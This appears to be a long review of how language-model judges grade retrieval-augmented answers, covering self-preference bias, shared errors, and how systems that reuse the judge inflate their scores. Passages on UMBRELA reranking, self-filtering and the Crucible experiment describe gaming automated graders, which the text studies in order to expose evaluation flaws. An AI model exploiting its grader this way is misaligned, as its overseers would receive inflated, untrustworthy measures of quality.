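Setting a pass mark or publishing a score requires the model's scores to match people's, and neither tau nor Pearson correlation measures that. The 2025 entry that got 0.48 from people and 0.79 from the model would fail a pass mark of 0.7 if people graded it and pass if the model did. The useful figure is the average difference between the model's scores and people's, ideally calculated for each system separately.

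*Flagging or blocking individual answers* requires agreement on single items, where the evidence is weakest. In TREC 2024, GPT-4o labelled 18% of the from-scratch pairs as unsupported, and the assessors agreed with about three quarters of those labels. But a developer who used the labels to remove unsupported sentences would have caught only about 40% of the pairs that the assessors considered unsupported. Some of those assessors were mistaken, so the true share is probably higher, but a problem this large is not apparent from a tau of 0.79. Benchmarks with labels for each claim, such as RAGTruth, are a better guide for this purpose.

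For any of these uses, the scores must agree with human graders on the quality that users care about. In 2025, human graders and GPT-OSS 120B both ranked the same entry first for support, but for completeness the human graders ranked it last of the 20 entries they graded, with a strict vital recall of 0.06.

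## When the same model writes and grades the answer

Many developers grade a RAG system with the model that already powers it. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering about AI policy, measured Ragas faithfulness with Mistral-7B-Instruct as both generator and judge. The WikiEval test used one model family for both roles. A model that wrote an unsupported claim may also accept it as judge, which researchers usually call self-preference. A shared model can raise a score in other ways, and the evidence for each is quite different.

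### How a shared model can raise the score

In the strict sense, *self-preference* is a judge model's reaction to the text itself. A language model writes by choosing words it rates as probable, so it also rates its own text as probable when grading it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that judges in effect treat this probability as quality. The judge might then score the Arlen answer too highly because of its phrasing, regardless of what the answer claims.

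*Shared errors* occur when a model misreads a passage in the same way as generator and as judge. Suppose the passage had said, "Ingrid Moe began the Arlen Bridge in 1928, and it opened three years later." A generator that misreads this might answer that the bridge opened in 1928. The same model might repeat the misreading when judging the answer against the passage, and mark the claim as supported. It would then also accept the claim if another model had written it.

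*Shared background knowledge* matters when the passages don't cover a claim, just as the Arlen passage doesn't mention the railway station. If the model learned in training that Moe designed the station, it may add that claim when writing the answer and then accept it when grading because it seems true. The faithfulness score is then too high, even if the claim is true.

Replacing the judge with an unrelated model should remove self-preference. It helps less with shared errors if the new model misreads the same passages, and it may not help at all with background knowledge that both models learned from the same websites.

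### A better model or a biased judge?

Suppose a judge gives its own model's answers an average of 8 and other models' answers an average of 6. The judge may be biased, or its model may write better answers. Either explanation fits the raw gap, a difficulty known as the identification problem.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the raw gap between a judge's scores for its own texts and for other models' texts can be misleading. Among ten current judges, the gap ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, which seemed to favour itself, to -0.90 for a small Qwen model, which seemed to mark itself down. It was +0.86 for GPT-5.5 and -0.67 for Grok 4.3. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences between the texts.

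One solution is to have other judges score the same answers. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, uses this formula:

self-preference = (judge's score for its own model − judge's score for other models) − (peers' score for the judge's model − peers' score for other models)

Suppose a judge gives its own model 8 and the others 6, while its peers give them 7 and 6. The judge's preference for its own model is then (8 − 6) − (7 − 6), or 1 point, and the other half of its 2-point gap reflects quality. The judge's general strictness cancels out because it lowers both of the judge's scores equally.

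With this formula, gpt-5.6-sol favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. It was the strictest of the three judges, but much less strict with its own answers. It also ranked another model from the same company second of nine, while the other two judges ranked that model fourth.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) does something similar with eleven vision-language models, each of which graded every model's conversations. It subtracts how generously each judge scores on average and how well each model performs on average, leaving only what is specific to the pair. All eleven models favoured themselves, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. If each model were equally likely to favour or penalise itself, all eleven would favour themselves about once in 2,000 tries. But judges' average scores for the same conversations differed by up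 to 32 points, so the choice of judge affected scores far more than whether the judge was grading itself.

Both methods treat the other judges as a neutral standard, which they may not be. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three people rated each answer on six qualities, including faithfulness. The same models then judged the answers. A regression explained each score as

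judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + adjustment for the quality being rated

The self-preference term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from other models in its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than equally good ones from other models, and also favoured answers from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than equally good ones from other models.

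Noise in the human ratings could explain some of this. The three raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28. When ratings are noisy, the regression subtracts only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest can appear as self-preference in any judge whose own answers are unusually good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the study, so their self-preference figures are probably a little too high.

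### How large self-preference is

Most recent studies that control for quality find some self-preference, but it varies a lot between judges. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with judges from three companies, self-preference was concentrated in Google's judge and negligible in Anthropic's and OpenAI's. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how safely models respond to children, found that judges were modestly lenient toward models from their own family, but adjusting for this barely changed how the models compared. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures the difference between a judge's preferences and human labels in several languages, then subtracts the same difference for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most pairs of related judges and generators, which indicates self-preference.

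Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge on one set of questions ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, and removing the detailed marking instructions didn't weaken it. The judges were evidently responding to something in the text.

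Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a strong challenge to the earlier literature. They looked only at questions that a judge had itself answered wrongly or less well than a competitor. The judge chose between its own bad answer and the better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and had the judge choose again:

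excess = probability of choosing its own bad answer − probability of choosing another model's bad answer

Only 10.4% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments exceeded this control. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time. That was 19 points above the control, so it must have voted for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. GPT-4 chose its own weaker news summaries less often than other models' weaker ones. On questions about a long passage, two of three judges showed no excess, and the third, Llama 4 Scout, showed an excess of 6.5 points.

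Those last two tasks are the closest to RAG, since the model works from a text it has been given. Their results suggest that whether the judge wrote the answer matters less in such tasks, though the judges were choosing the better answer rather than checking each claim against a source.

The control doesn't make the other 89.6% harmless. A judge that can't answer a question often can't recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. When the same model writes and grades, its errors as a writer fall on exactly the questions where it is weak as a judge. If it accepts 62% of its own wrong answers, all of those are a problem for the developer, not only the 19 percentage points that depend on authorship. Roytburg and colleagues' result therefore suggests that much of what looked like self-preference comes from the judge's own difficulty with the question.

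### Preference among the FACTS Grounding judges

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark is closer to a faithfulness metric. Its prompts contain documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and a response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, all of which the benchmark also evaluated. The researchers report that models generally rated their own outputs higher than other models' outputs, by 3.23% on average, but don't explain how they calculated this figure.

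In a rough check using the scores Jacovi and colleagues published, the three judge models scored their own responses an average of 2.0 percentage points higher than each other's. The gap was 2.7 points after Jacovi and colleagues counted responses that didn't properly address the request as failures. Differences in response quality and judge strictness cancel out in these averages because all three models judged their own responses and each other's.

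They don't cancel for a single judge. The last column below corrects for quality by subtracting a neutral judge's preference. For example, it uses Claude's scores to find how much better Gemini's responses were than GPT-4o's.

| Judge | Own score minus the other two models' | After subtracting a neutral judge's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +2.1 | -1.2 |
| GPT-4o | -0.1 | +3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.0 | +4.2 |

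Gemini's raw gap appears to reflect better responses. GPT-4o seems less impartial than it first looks, because it ranked its own responses second of the three, while both other judges ranked them last. The original scores have margins of error of 2 to 3 points, so the individual figures are approximate.

A preference of 2 or 3 points can still determine which model ranks first when scores are close. Gemini and Claude had overall scores of 82.7 and 82.2 before the adjustment for unhelpful responses, and each ranked first of the three models when it was the judge. But this preference is small compared with the judges' ordinary errors. In a separate test with human labels, the judges passed between 32% and 56% of the responses that weren't properly grounded, even with the best prompt for each judge. The benchmark's second version replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The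 FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes this version, again gives self-preference as the reason for using more than one judge.

### An early test with passages instead of answers

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested for self-preference in RAG in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 rewrite 1,000 passages from each of two question-answering datasets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The models then acted as rerankers, rating each passage from 1 to 5 for how well it would help answer a question, and as generators, answering questions from pairs of passages.

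The models showed no general self-preference in either job. GPT-3.5 rated human-written and rewritten passages about equally when asked about usefulness, although it favoured the rewritten ones when asked only about quality. When one passage in a pair was true and the other false, both models usually relied on the true one.

LLaMA-2 was an exception as a reranker. On Natural Questions, it rated its own versions 0.56 points above the human originals, more than double the gap under the general quality prompt. But it also rated GPT-3.5's versions 0.44 points above the originals, so most of its preference was for model-written text in general. Judges may be favoring probable wording, since the rewritten passages were also more predictable to a third model, GPT-2. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this more directly by recording how probable each response is under the judge model, then checking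 whether this accounts for preferences between model families.

The title of Chen and colleagues' paper is broader than its evidence. No model in the study graded an answer for faithfulness, and choosing a passage to read differs from accepting a claim. Self-preference also grew when both passages were false. LLaMA-2 then relied on its own version over the one from GPT-3.5 68% of the time, compared with 48% when pairs of true passages were included. A true passage seems to have limited the bias, so the study offers little reassurance about a judge grading claims that nothing in the passages supports.

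### Shared errors

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that they don't count as similar just because both are often right. Errors matched more often between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models.

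The same is true of judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges, this is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, treating the judges as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared once Hossain and colleagues accounted for the shared errors.

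Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, the probability model that DeepEval offers as an alternative judge. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the human raters sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten rules.

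These studies compare models doing the same job, but evidence about same-model judging has to link a model's writing to its grading. The MMLU results show such a link, since a judge that had answered a question wrongly often accepted other models' wrong answers to it. For answers written from passages, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) comes closest. It measured how often answers contained added claims when the supplied text only partly covered the question, leaving a gap that the model may fill.

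| Judge | Added claims found in Claude Haiku's answers | Added claims found in Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Haiku graded its own answers and Llama's as equally good on this measure, but Sonnet, a stronger model, graded Haiku's as clearly worse. If Sonnet's grades are correct, Haiku missed more than half of the problems in its own answers and a little over a third of those in Llama's.

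Most of the difference between the judges comes from Haiku's general leniency, since it missed many problems in Llama's answers too. The gap was larger on Haiku's own answers, which is consistent with some self-preference. But the two generators also write differently, and *When the Knowledge Runs Out* states that its data can't separate these two explanations. Shared errors or shared background knowledge could also have contributed. Sonnet belongs to the same family as Haiku, so it may have missed some of the same claims, and a judge from outside that family could find more.

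### Shared background knowledge

A faithfulness judge should not use outside knowledge. The most detailed test of whether judges can avoid it uses reference answers instead of passages. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade against it, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge that follows instructions should accept answers that match the wrong reference and reject the true answer.

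Many judges became much less accurate on science questions with a random replacement. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version.

Llama must have made errors on both halves of the altered test, one with answers that matched the wrong reference and the other with true answers. Its overall accuracy was 36.2%, so it could have been right on at most 72.4% of either half. It therefore accepted at least 27.6% of the true answers even though the reference contradicted them. To approve the railway claim, a judge would have to make a similar mistake, accepting the claim because it seems true and not because the supplied text supports it.

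Another experiment suggests that background knowledge is the cause. Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had originally got wrong and used its own wrong answers as the references, and accuracy barely changed. The judges could follow a false reference as long as it matched their own answer. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning prompts did not solve the problem.

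Some random replacements were absurd, such as an unrelated person in place of a famous goalkeeper, so a judge might reasonably have suspected a mistake in the reference. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o still scored only 77.1% on the science questions, but GPT-5 scored 98.1%. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when it disagreed with human graders, and warns that stronger models could make the problem worse. The GPT-5 results are evidence against that, at least for short answers with an explicit reference.

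Grading may be harder when the reference doesn't mention a claim than when it contradicts the judge's background knowledge. A wrong reference at least gives the judge a reason to doubt that knowledge, but nothing in the Arlen passage conflicts with the railway claim. One of the judge prompts in FACTS Grounding addresses this by forbidding the use of world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". Some of the labels from TREC's 2024 assessors suggest that people find this difficult too.

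Using a different model as the judge is a weak remedy here. Dietz and colleagues warn that models' training data overlaps so much that a bias may persist even when the judge comes from a different model family. Every large model has probably learned a widely repeated fact about a famous architect. Obscure facts are safer because a second model is less likely to have learned them.

### Three generators crossed with three judges

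*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), the most careful test of same-model judging in RAG, controls the errors as well as the judges. It used GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to both write and grade answers.

1. They chose 300 questions from GaRAGe, a RAG benchmark with human-written answers and labels showing which passages answer each question.
2. For each question, a language model picked one claim that the answer depended on and rewrote every passage that stated or implied it. For a question about the basketball player Caitlin Clark, a 48% rise in league attendance became 35%.
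3. A set of automatic checks confirmed, among other things, that the altered passages agreed with one another and no longer revealed the original claim. The altered passages for 275 questions passed every check, and the main results use only these.
4. All three generators answered each question from the altered passages.
5. All three judges compared every answer with the original passages and flagged any factual error. They didn't know what had changed or which model had written the answer.

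A generator that correctly reported 35% from its own passages therefore gave an answer that contradicted the judge's passages. GPT-5.4 separately labelled whether each answer adopted the altered claim.

Judges were about as accurate on their own model's answers (an average F1 of 84.4%) as on the others' (83.4%). But the three generators wrote different answers, and Grok refused far more often than GPT, so this comparison mixes the judge's behaviour with the difficulty of the material. Selvam and Ghosh therefore compared judges on the same answer. A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0:

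same-model difference = matching judge's flag − average of the other two judges' flags

For instance, one question was about how recent changes by the SEC, the US financial regulator, had affected the reporting of leases. GPT's answer avoided the altered claim but credited the SEC with an accounting rule that the passages attribute to a different body, the FASB. Grok flagged it. If Gemini had flagged it too and GPT hadn't, the difference would be 0 − (1 + 1) ÷ 2, or −1. If only Grok had flagged it, the difference would be −0.5.

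Averaging over many answers gives these results in percentage points:

| Answers | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the altered claim | -0.5 | -2.7 to +1.7 |
| Avoided the altered claim | -4.3 | -6.6 to -2.0 |
| All | -2.2 | -3.8 to -0.6 |

When an answer contained the planted error, the model that wrote it caught it about as often as the others did. The gap varies by model, at -3.8 points for GPT, -3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, but Gemini caught more planted errors than the other judges no matter which model had written the answer. Subtracting each judge's and each generator's average catch rate, as *Composition, Not Conversation* does with scores, leaves all three gaps within about half a point of zero, so the case against self-preference on planted errors is stronger than the separate results suggest.

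### Why judges flagged fewer of their own answers

Selvam and Ghosh attribute the 4.3-point gap to a mismatch between the labels and the judges' task. The labels record only whether an answer adopted the altered claim, but the judges were looking for any error. A flag on an answer that avoided the altered claim therefore counts as a false positive even if the judge found a different mistake, as Grok did in the SEC answer. In a human review of 25 such flags, 22 identified real errors of another kind, two were due to mistakes in the labels, one was unclear, and none was a genuine false alarm. Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the gap isn't evidence of leniency.

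The review arguably supports the opposite conclusion. The mismatch explains why valid flags look like false positives, but not why the matching judge raises fewer of them. If most of the extra flags from the other judges were correct, the matching judge was missing real errors in its own model's answers. Across all 300 questions, judges flagged 16% of their own model's answers in this group and 20% of other models' answers. After adjusting for strictness, all three judges still flagged their own model's answers less than expected, by 1.3 to 4.7 points, with GPT showing the largest difference.

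The gap fell to exactly zero when Selvam and Ghosh left out refusals, reports of conflicting evidence and unrelated answers, but this does little to support their reading. Only about 15 answers that avoided the altered claim remained, and no judge had flagged any of them, so there could be no gap.

Refusals and reports of conflicting evidence accounted for 176 of the 209 apparent false positives, which suggests a different explanation. A refusal can be a real error, because the original passages may contain the answer that the generator reported as missing. A model that requires a lot of evidence before answering may apply the same standard when judging and accept its own refusal. The resulting leniency would come from a shared standard rather than a preference for familiar text.

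Settling this would require reviewing answers that the other judges flagged and the matching judge didn't. The existing review found no missed errors in 31 unflagged cases, but it didn't select them for disagreement between judges. It also relied on one reviewer, and the labels came from GPT-5.4, which was one of the judges.

The experiment with planted errors also barely tests whether a model repeats its own misreading. In the basketball example, the generator read its passages correctly and the error came from the alteration, so a judge with the original passages only had to notice that 35% wasn't 48%. The experiment doesn't test the railway problem either, because the original claim was usually true. The judge's prior knowledge would have helped it reject the altered claim, whereas knowledge about the station would make the unsupported claim easier to accept.

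A test of shared errors would need mistakes that generators make naturally, human labels for each claim, and several judges for each answer. The near-zero result is good evidence that a judge doesn't overlook an obvious contradiction just because its own model wrote it, but it doesn't show that the same is true of subtler mistakes.

### Is grading by a model circular in principle?

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that experiments can't fix this kind of evaluation. In their account, a claim is justified only by observations and by rules of inference independently shown to be correct. A language model's output is neither, so when one model makes a claim and another approves it, the system has two generated statements and no new observation. Treating the approval as evidence makes the justification circular, and a stronger judge doesn't help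 because it still only generates text.

This is a fair description of a judge that sees only the answer, but a faithfulness judge also has the retrieved passages. Romanchuk and Bondar classify the result of a database query as an observation, and retrieved text is much the same. The verdict on the railway claim can therefore depend on the content of the passage, not just on how plausible the claim seems to the model.

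Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the judge adds no observation because the generator had already seen the same passages. That is true, but the generated answer doesn't show whether the generator used them. Checking each claim against the passages shows this if the judge reads reliably. The main disagreement is over whether a language model's reading could ever count as an established rule. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude it because the output is generated, but a developer who has measured the judge's errors against human labels has at least some independent grounds for trusting the judge.

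A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the passages support 90% of a system's claims and the judge passes 85% of the supported ones. The value of a pass then depends on how many unsupported claims also get through:

| Unsupported claims that the judge passes | Passed claims that are really supported |
|---|---|
| 29% | 96% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 85% | 90% |

The top row uses the error rates estimated earlier from Kumar and colleagues' results. In the bottom row, the judge passes supported and unsupported claims equally often, so a claim it approves is still 90% likely to be supported, the same as before judging. The argument from principle is fully correct only in that case. Shared errors and background knowledge move a same-model judge down the table, and how far depends on the kind of claim. On a planted contradiction, GPT, Grok and Gemini each did about as well as an outside judge.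 A same-model judge could be close to the bottom row on a claim like the one about the railway station, which the passages don't address but the model already treats as true.

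## When the system uses the judge that will grade it

An evaluation isn't independent if the system being graded already uses the judge, even when a different model generates the answers. A judge that helped choose the passages or approve the draft will probably approve of them again when it grades the answer. The clearest evidence comes from search, where researchers disagree about whether language models can replace human assessors. More recent experiments extend this evidence to written answers.

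### How a judge gets into a system

Developers put judges inside RAG systems because judges are fairly good at telling useful text from useless text. There are four common ways to do it:

- *Reranking:* a language model grades the passages that the retriever found and moves the best ones to the top.
- *Filtering:* the system checks its own draft and removes claims or whole answers that fail.
- *Training:* developers reward the generator for answers that score well, so that it learns to write more of them.
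- *Test writing:* a model writes the questions, and often the correct answers, that developers use to compare versions of the system.

None of this requires intent to cheat. A developer who believes that a faithfulness metric is accurate has good reason to run it on drafts before users see them. The overlap can also be accidental, because reranking passages and grading them take nearly the same prompt.

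*LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, by Dietz and colleagues, lists ways that grading by models can mislead. Its case study of Valence, a workplace AI coaching company, describes a shift from grading finished conversations to scoring each turn live, so that the system can intervene when quality drops. The same score would then be used both to measure the product and to control it.

### The proposal to replace human assessors

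Search evaluations depend on relevance labels, which record how useful each passage is for a question. Human assessors have traditionally written these labels at TREC. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) is an open-source reproduction of a labelling tool from Microsoft Bing. It gives GPT-4o a question and a passage and has it grade the passage from 0 to 3.

TREC's 2024 RAG track provided a large test. Competing systems ranked 100 passages for each of 301 questions, and assessors labelled passages for 27 of the questions. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, scored the systems with the human labels and again with UMBRELA's. They used NDCG, a score that rewards a system for putting the best passages first:

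DCG = grade of passage 1 ÷ log₂ 2 + grade of passage 2 ÷ log₂ 3 + grade of passage 3 ÷ log₂ 4 + …

NDCG = DCG of the system's order ÷ DCG of the best possible order

A passage in third place earns half of what it would earn in first place, and a perfect order scores 1.

Kendall's tau between the two rankings of systems was 0.89, so UMBRELA reversed only about 5% or 6% of the pairs. Agreement on individual questions was much lower, at 0.553. Upadhyay and colleagues also tried having UMBRELA filter the passages before people labelled them, and having people edit its labels. Neither procedure produced a ranking closer to the fully human one than UMBRELA alone did. They concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for comparing systems.

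### Agreement at the top of the ranking

Clarke and Dietz (2024) dispute this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They point out that Faggioli and colleagues had earlier found a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 and still advised against replacing human assessors. They also argue that weak systems inflate tau.

Researchers mostly need to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the 20 systems that scored highest with human labels, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs. UMBRELA's top system ranked fifth with human labels, and the top system with human labels ranked sixth with UMBRELA.

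One system ranked 5th with UMBRELA's labels but 28th with human ones, an especially large gap. Clarke's team had built it to test whether a system could exploit automatic grading. It pooled passages from 15 preliminary searches and ordered them mainly by GPT-4o's judgments of their relevance. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so a system can apparently benefit without copying the judge exactly.

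A simpler entry from the same team shows why developers would still want to use such a component. It reordered the track's baseline ranking with another relevance prompt, which raised the baseline from 9th to 4th place by human assessment and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA.

### Why a good component can be a bad measure

Clarke and Dietz argue that grading passages for relevance is the same task as ranking them by relevance, so a judge is just another ranking method, possibly a very good one. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* compares the judge with BM25, a standard keyword search formula. If researchers treated BM25's top ten results as the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept that as a test.

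Suppose the retriever finds three passages for the question about when the Arlen Bridge opened and who designed it. The judge overrates the second one, which gives the date of a reopening:

| Passage | Human grade | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931. Ingrid Moe designed it." | 3 | 2 |
| "The Arlen Bridge reopened in 1968 after Karl Lund's repairs." | 1 | 3 |
| "The Arlen ferry does not run in winter." | 0 | 0 |

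If the retriever lists them in reverse order, with the ferry first, the NDCG from the human grades is (0 + 1 × 0.63 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ (3 + 1 × 0.63), or 0.59. The next table gives the scores for this order and for two ways of improving it:

| Order of the passages | NDCG, human grades | NDCG, judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Sorted by the judge's grades | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sorted by the human grades | 1.00 | 0.91 |

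Sorting by the judge's grades improves the ranking, because the judge correctly puts the ferry passage last. But the judge then gives the result a perfect score, even though the wrong passage is at the top. Any system that finds these three passages and sorts them by the judge's grades will also score 1.00. The judge's score can still reflect which passages a system found, but not how well it ordered them.

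The last row also shows that a system that orders the passages better than the judge does gets a lower score for it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* quotes the TREC researcher Ian Soboroff's warning that when a model writes the labels, it sets "a ceiling on performance".

### If every system reranked with UMBRELA

To see what would happen if this practice spread, Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's official labels to reorder every ranking the teams had submitted. They then scored the new rankings with both human labels and UMBRELA's. The scores from human labels consistently rose, so the reranking had improved the systems.

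Agreement between the two sets of scores fell. The table gives tau for groups of systems chosen by their human scores. Clarke and Dietz left out the 15 weakest of the 75 systems.

| Systems compared | As submitted | After reranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | -0.40 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs that UMBRELA ordered differently from people rose from about 8% to 18%. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which suggests nearly perfect search, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

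The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the falling correlations. A tau of -0.40 among five systems means that UMBRELA reversed seven of the ten pairs, but about a quarter of random orderings would do at least as badly. Among the top 20, most of the disagreement existed before reranking. Giving every system the same final stage also makes them more alike, and so harder to rank by any method. Some of the drop from 0.84 to 0.63 may therefore be noise, but noise wouldn't give twelve systems near-perfect scores.

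With human labels for only 27 questions and no error bars, the order of the leading systems is uncertain even by human assessment, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. They argue that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to replace human assessors, especially when later researchers will reuse the labels. The grades in the experiment are for passages, not answers, so they don't show how much a RAG system's faithfulness or completeness score would rise.

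The simulation is an extreme case, because the systems used exactly the labels that graded them. But a developer could do the same today without running UMBRELA, because the TREC RAG Track's notice *TREC 2024 RAG UMBRELA Qrels Released* links to UMBRELA's labels for all 301 questions. Keeping the judge's model secret might not help much. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reports that UMBRELA performs much the same with DeepSeek V3 in place of GPT-4o, so a developer could probably approximate its labels with another model.

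Each side's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in dispute. The tau of 0.89 shows that UMBRELA reproduced the overall ranking well in a year when few of the systems contained a judge. That agreement may not last as more systems adopt similar components. Members of the two groups have since written papers together. Nick Craswell, a co-author of the 2024 study, also co-wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, which repeats the simulation. The RAG track still used both human and automatic assessment in 2025, according to Upadhyay and colleagues' overview.

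### Judges and rankers that think alike

A system may benefit even if it doesn't contain the judge, if it contains a model that makes similar choices. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested this in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, using 97 questions from two earlier TREC tracks. They had several language models rerank the 100 passages that BM25 had found for each question. For comparison, they used the human labels to put the same passages in an ideal order, then made worse versions by swapping some of the best passages with some of the worst. Gemini models acted as judges.

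These are some of the NDCG scores for the 43 questions from 2019:

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Reranked by FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.712 | 0.926 |
| Reranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal order from human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Ideal order with the top two and bottom two swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 |

The ideal order scored far higher than every language model's ranking under human labels, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored it below all of them. The FLAN-T5-XXL ranking and the damaged ideal order scored equally well under human labels, but Gemini's scores for them differed by 0.14.

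Balog and colleagues call this a clear bias towards rankers built on language models. The size of the bias is uncertain, however, because the same human labels were used to create the ideal order and to give it its score of 0.892. If an assessor mislabelled a passage, the ideal order contains the mistake and gets credit for it under the human labels, while an accurate judge would mark it down. A new set of human labels would show how much of the reversal comes from such mistakes and how much from errors that the judge and the rankers share.

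The style of the text didn't seem to affect the judge's grades. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 4,000 passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the new versions slightly more low grades than the originals. Rewriting the passages in the ideal order didn't significantly change that order's score either. The advantage evidently came from which passages the rankers chose, so it differs from the self-preference that researchers find when a model grades its own writing. The test covered only one pair of models from the same family, so it doesn't rule out a bias towards model-written text elsewhere.

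### Filtering an answer with its own judge

The same mechanism applies to faithfulness. Suppose a judge passes 85% of supported claims and 29% of unsupported ones, the rates estimated earlier from Kumar and colleagues' results. Systems A and B each write 100 claims. The passages support 90 of A's claims and 60 of B's. Both systems then delete every claim the judge rejects.

System A keeps about 77 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones, so the share of its claims that the passages support rises from 90% to 96%. System B keeps 51 supported claims and about 12 unsupported ones, which raises its share from 60% to 81%. Users of both systems see fewer false statements.

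| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims before filtering | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's score before filtering | 79% | 63% |
| Supported claims after filtering | 96% | 81% |
| Same judge's score after filtering | 100% | 100% |

If the judge gives the same verdicts each time, both systems now have perfect scores, although one in five of B's remaining claims is unsupported. The filter keeps every claim the judge approved, including those it approved wrongly. Another judge with the same error rates but independent errors would score the filtered answers at 83% for A and 75% for B, which still ranks A higher.

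The faithfulness score also doesn't account for the supported claims that filtering removes. Each system has lost 15% of these claims, some of which the user may have needed. A nugget recall score could detect that loss, unless the system had also used the nuggets.

### Known prompts and predictable nuggets

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested this with complete reports. They built Crucible, a system that writes its own list of nuggets and then assembles a report from cited sentences that cover them. Auto-ARGUE, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, graded the reports on nugget coverage and citation support.

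The test used 19 report requests from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track. Human assessors had written the nuggets without a language model, after reading documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. This was the reason for choosing the collection, since a shared model couldn't explain any overlap with Crucible's nuggets.

The researchers compared the basic system with versions that had information about the evaluation. Access to the judge's prompts raised the citation support score by 18% to 20% but usually lowered nugget recall, because the system used the prompts only to discard sentences. Access to the human-written nuggets raised nugget recall by 44% to 59%. With both kinds of information, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

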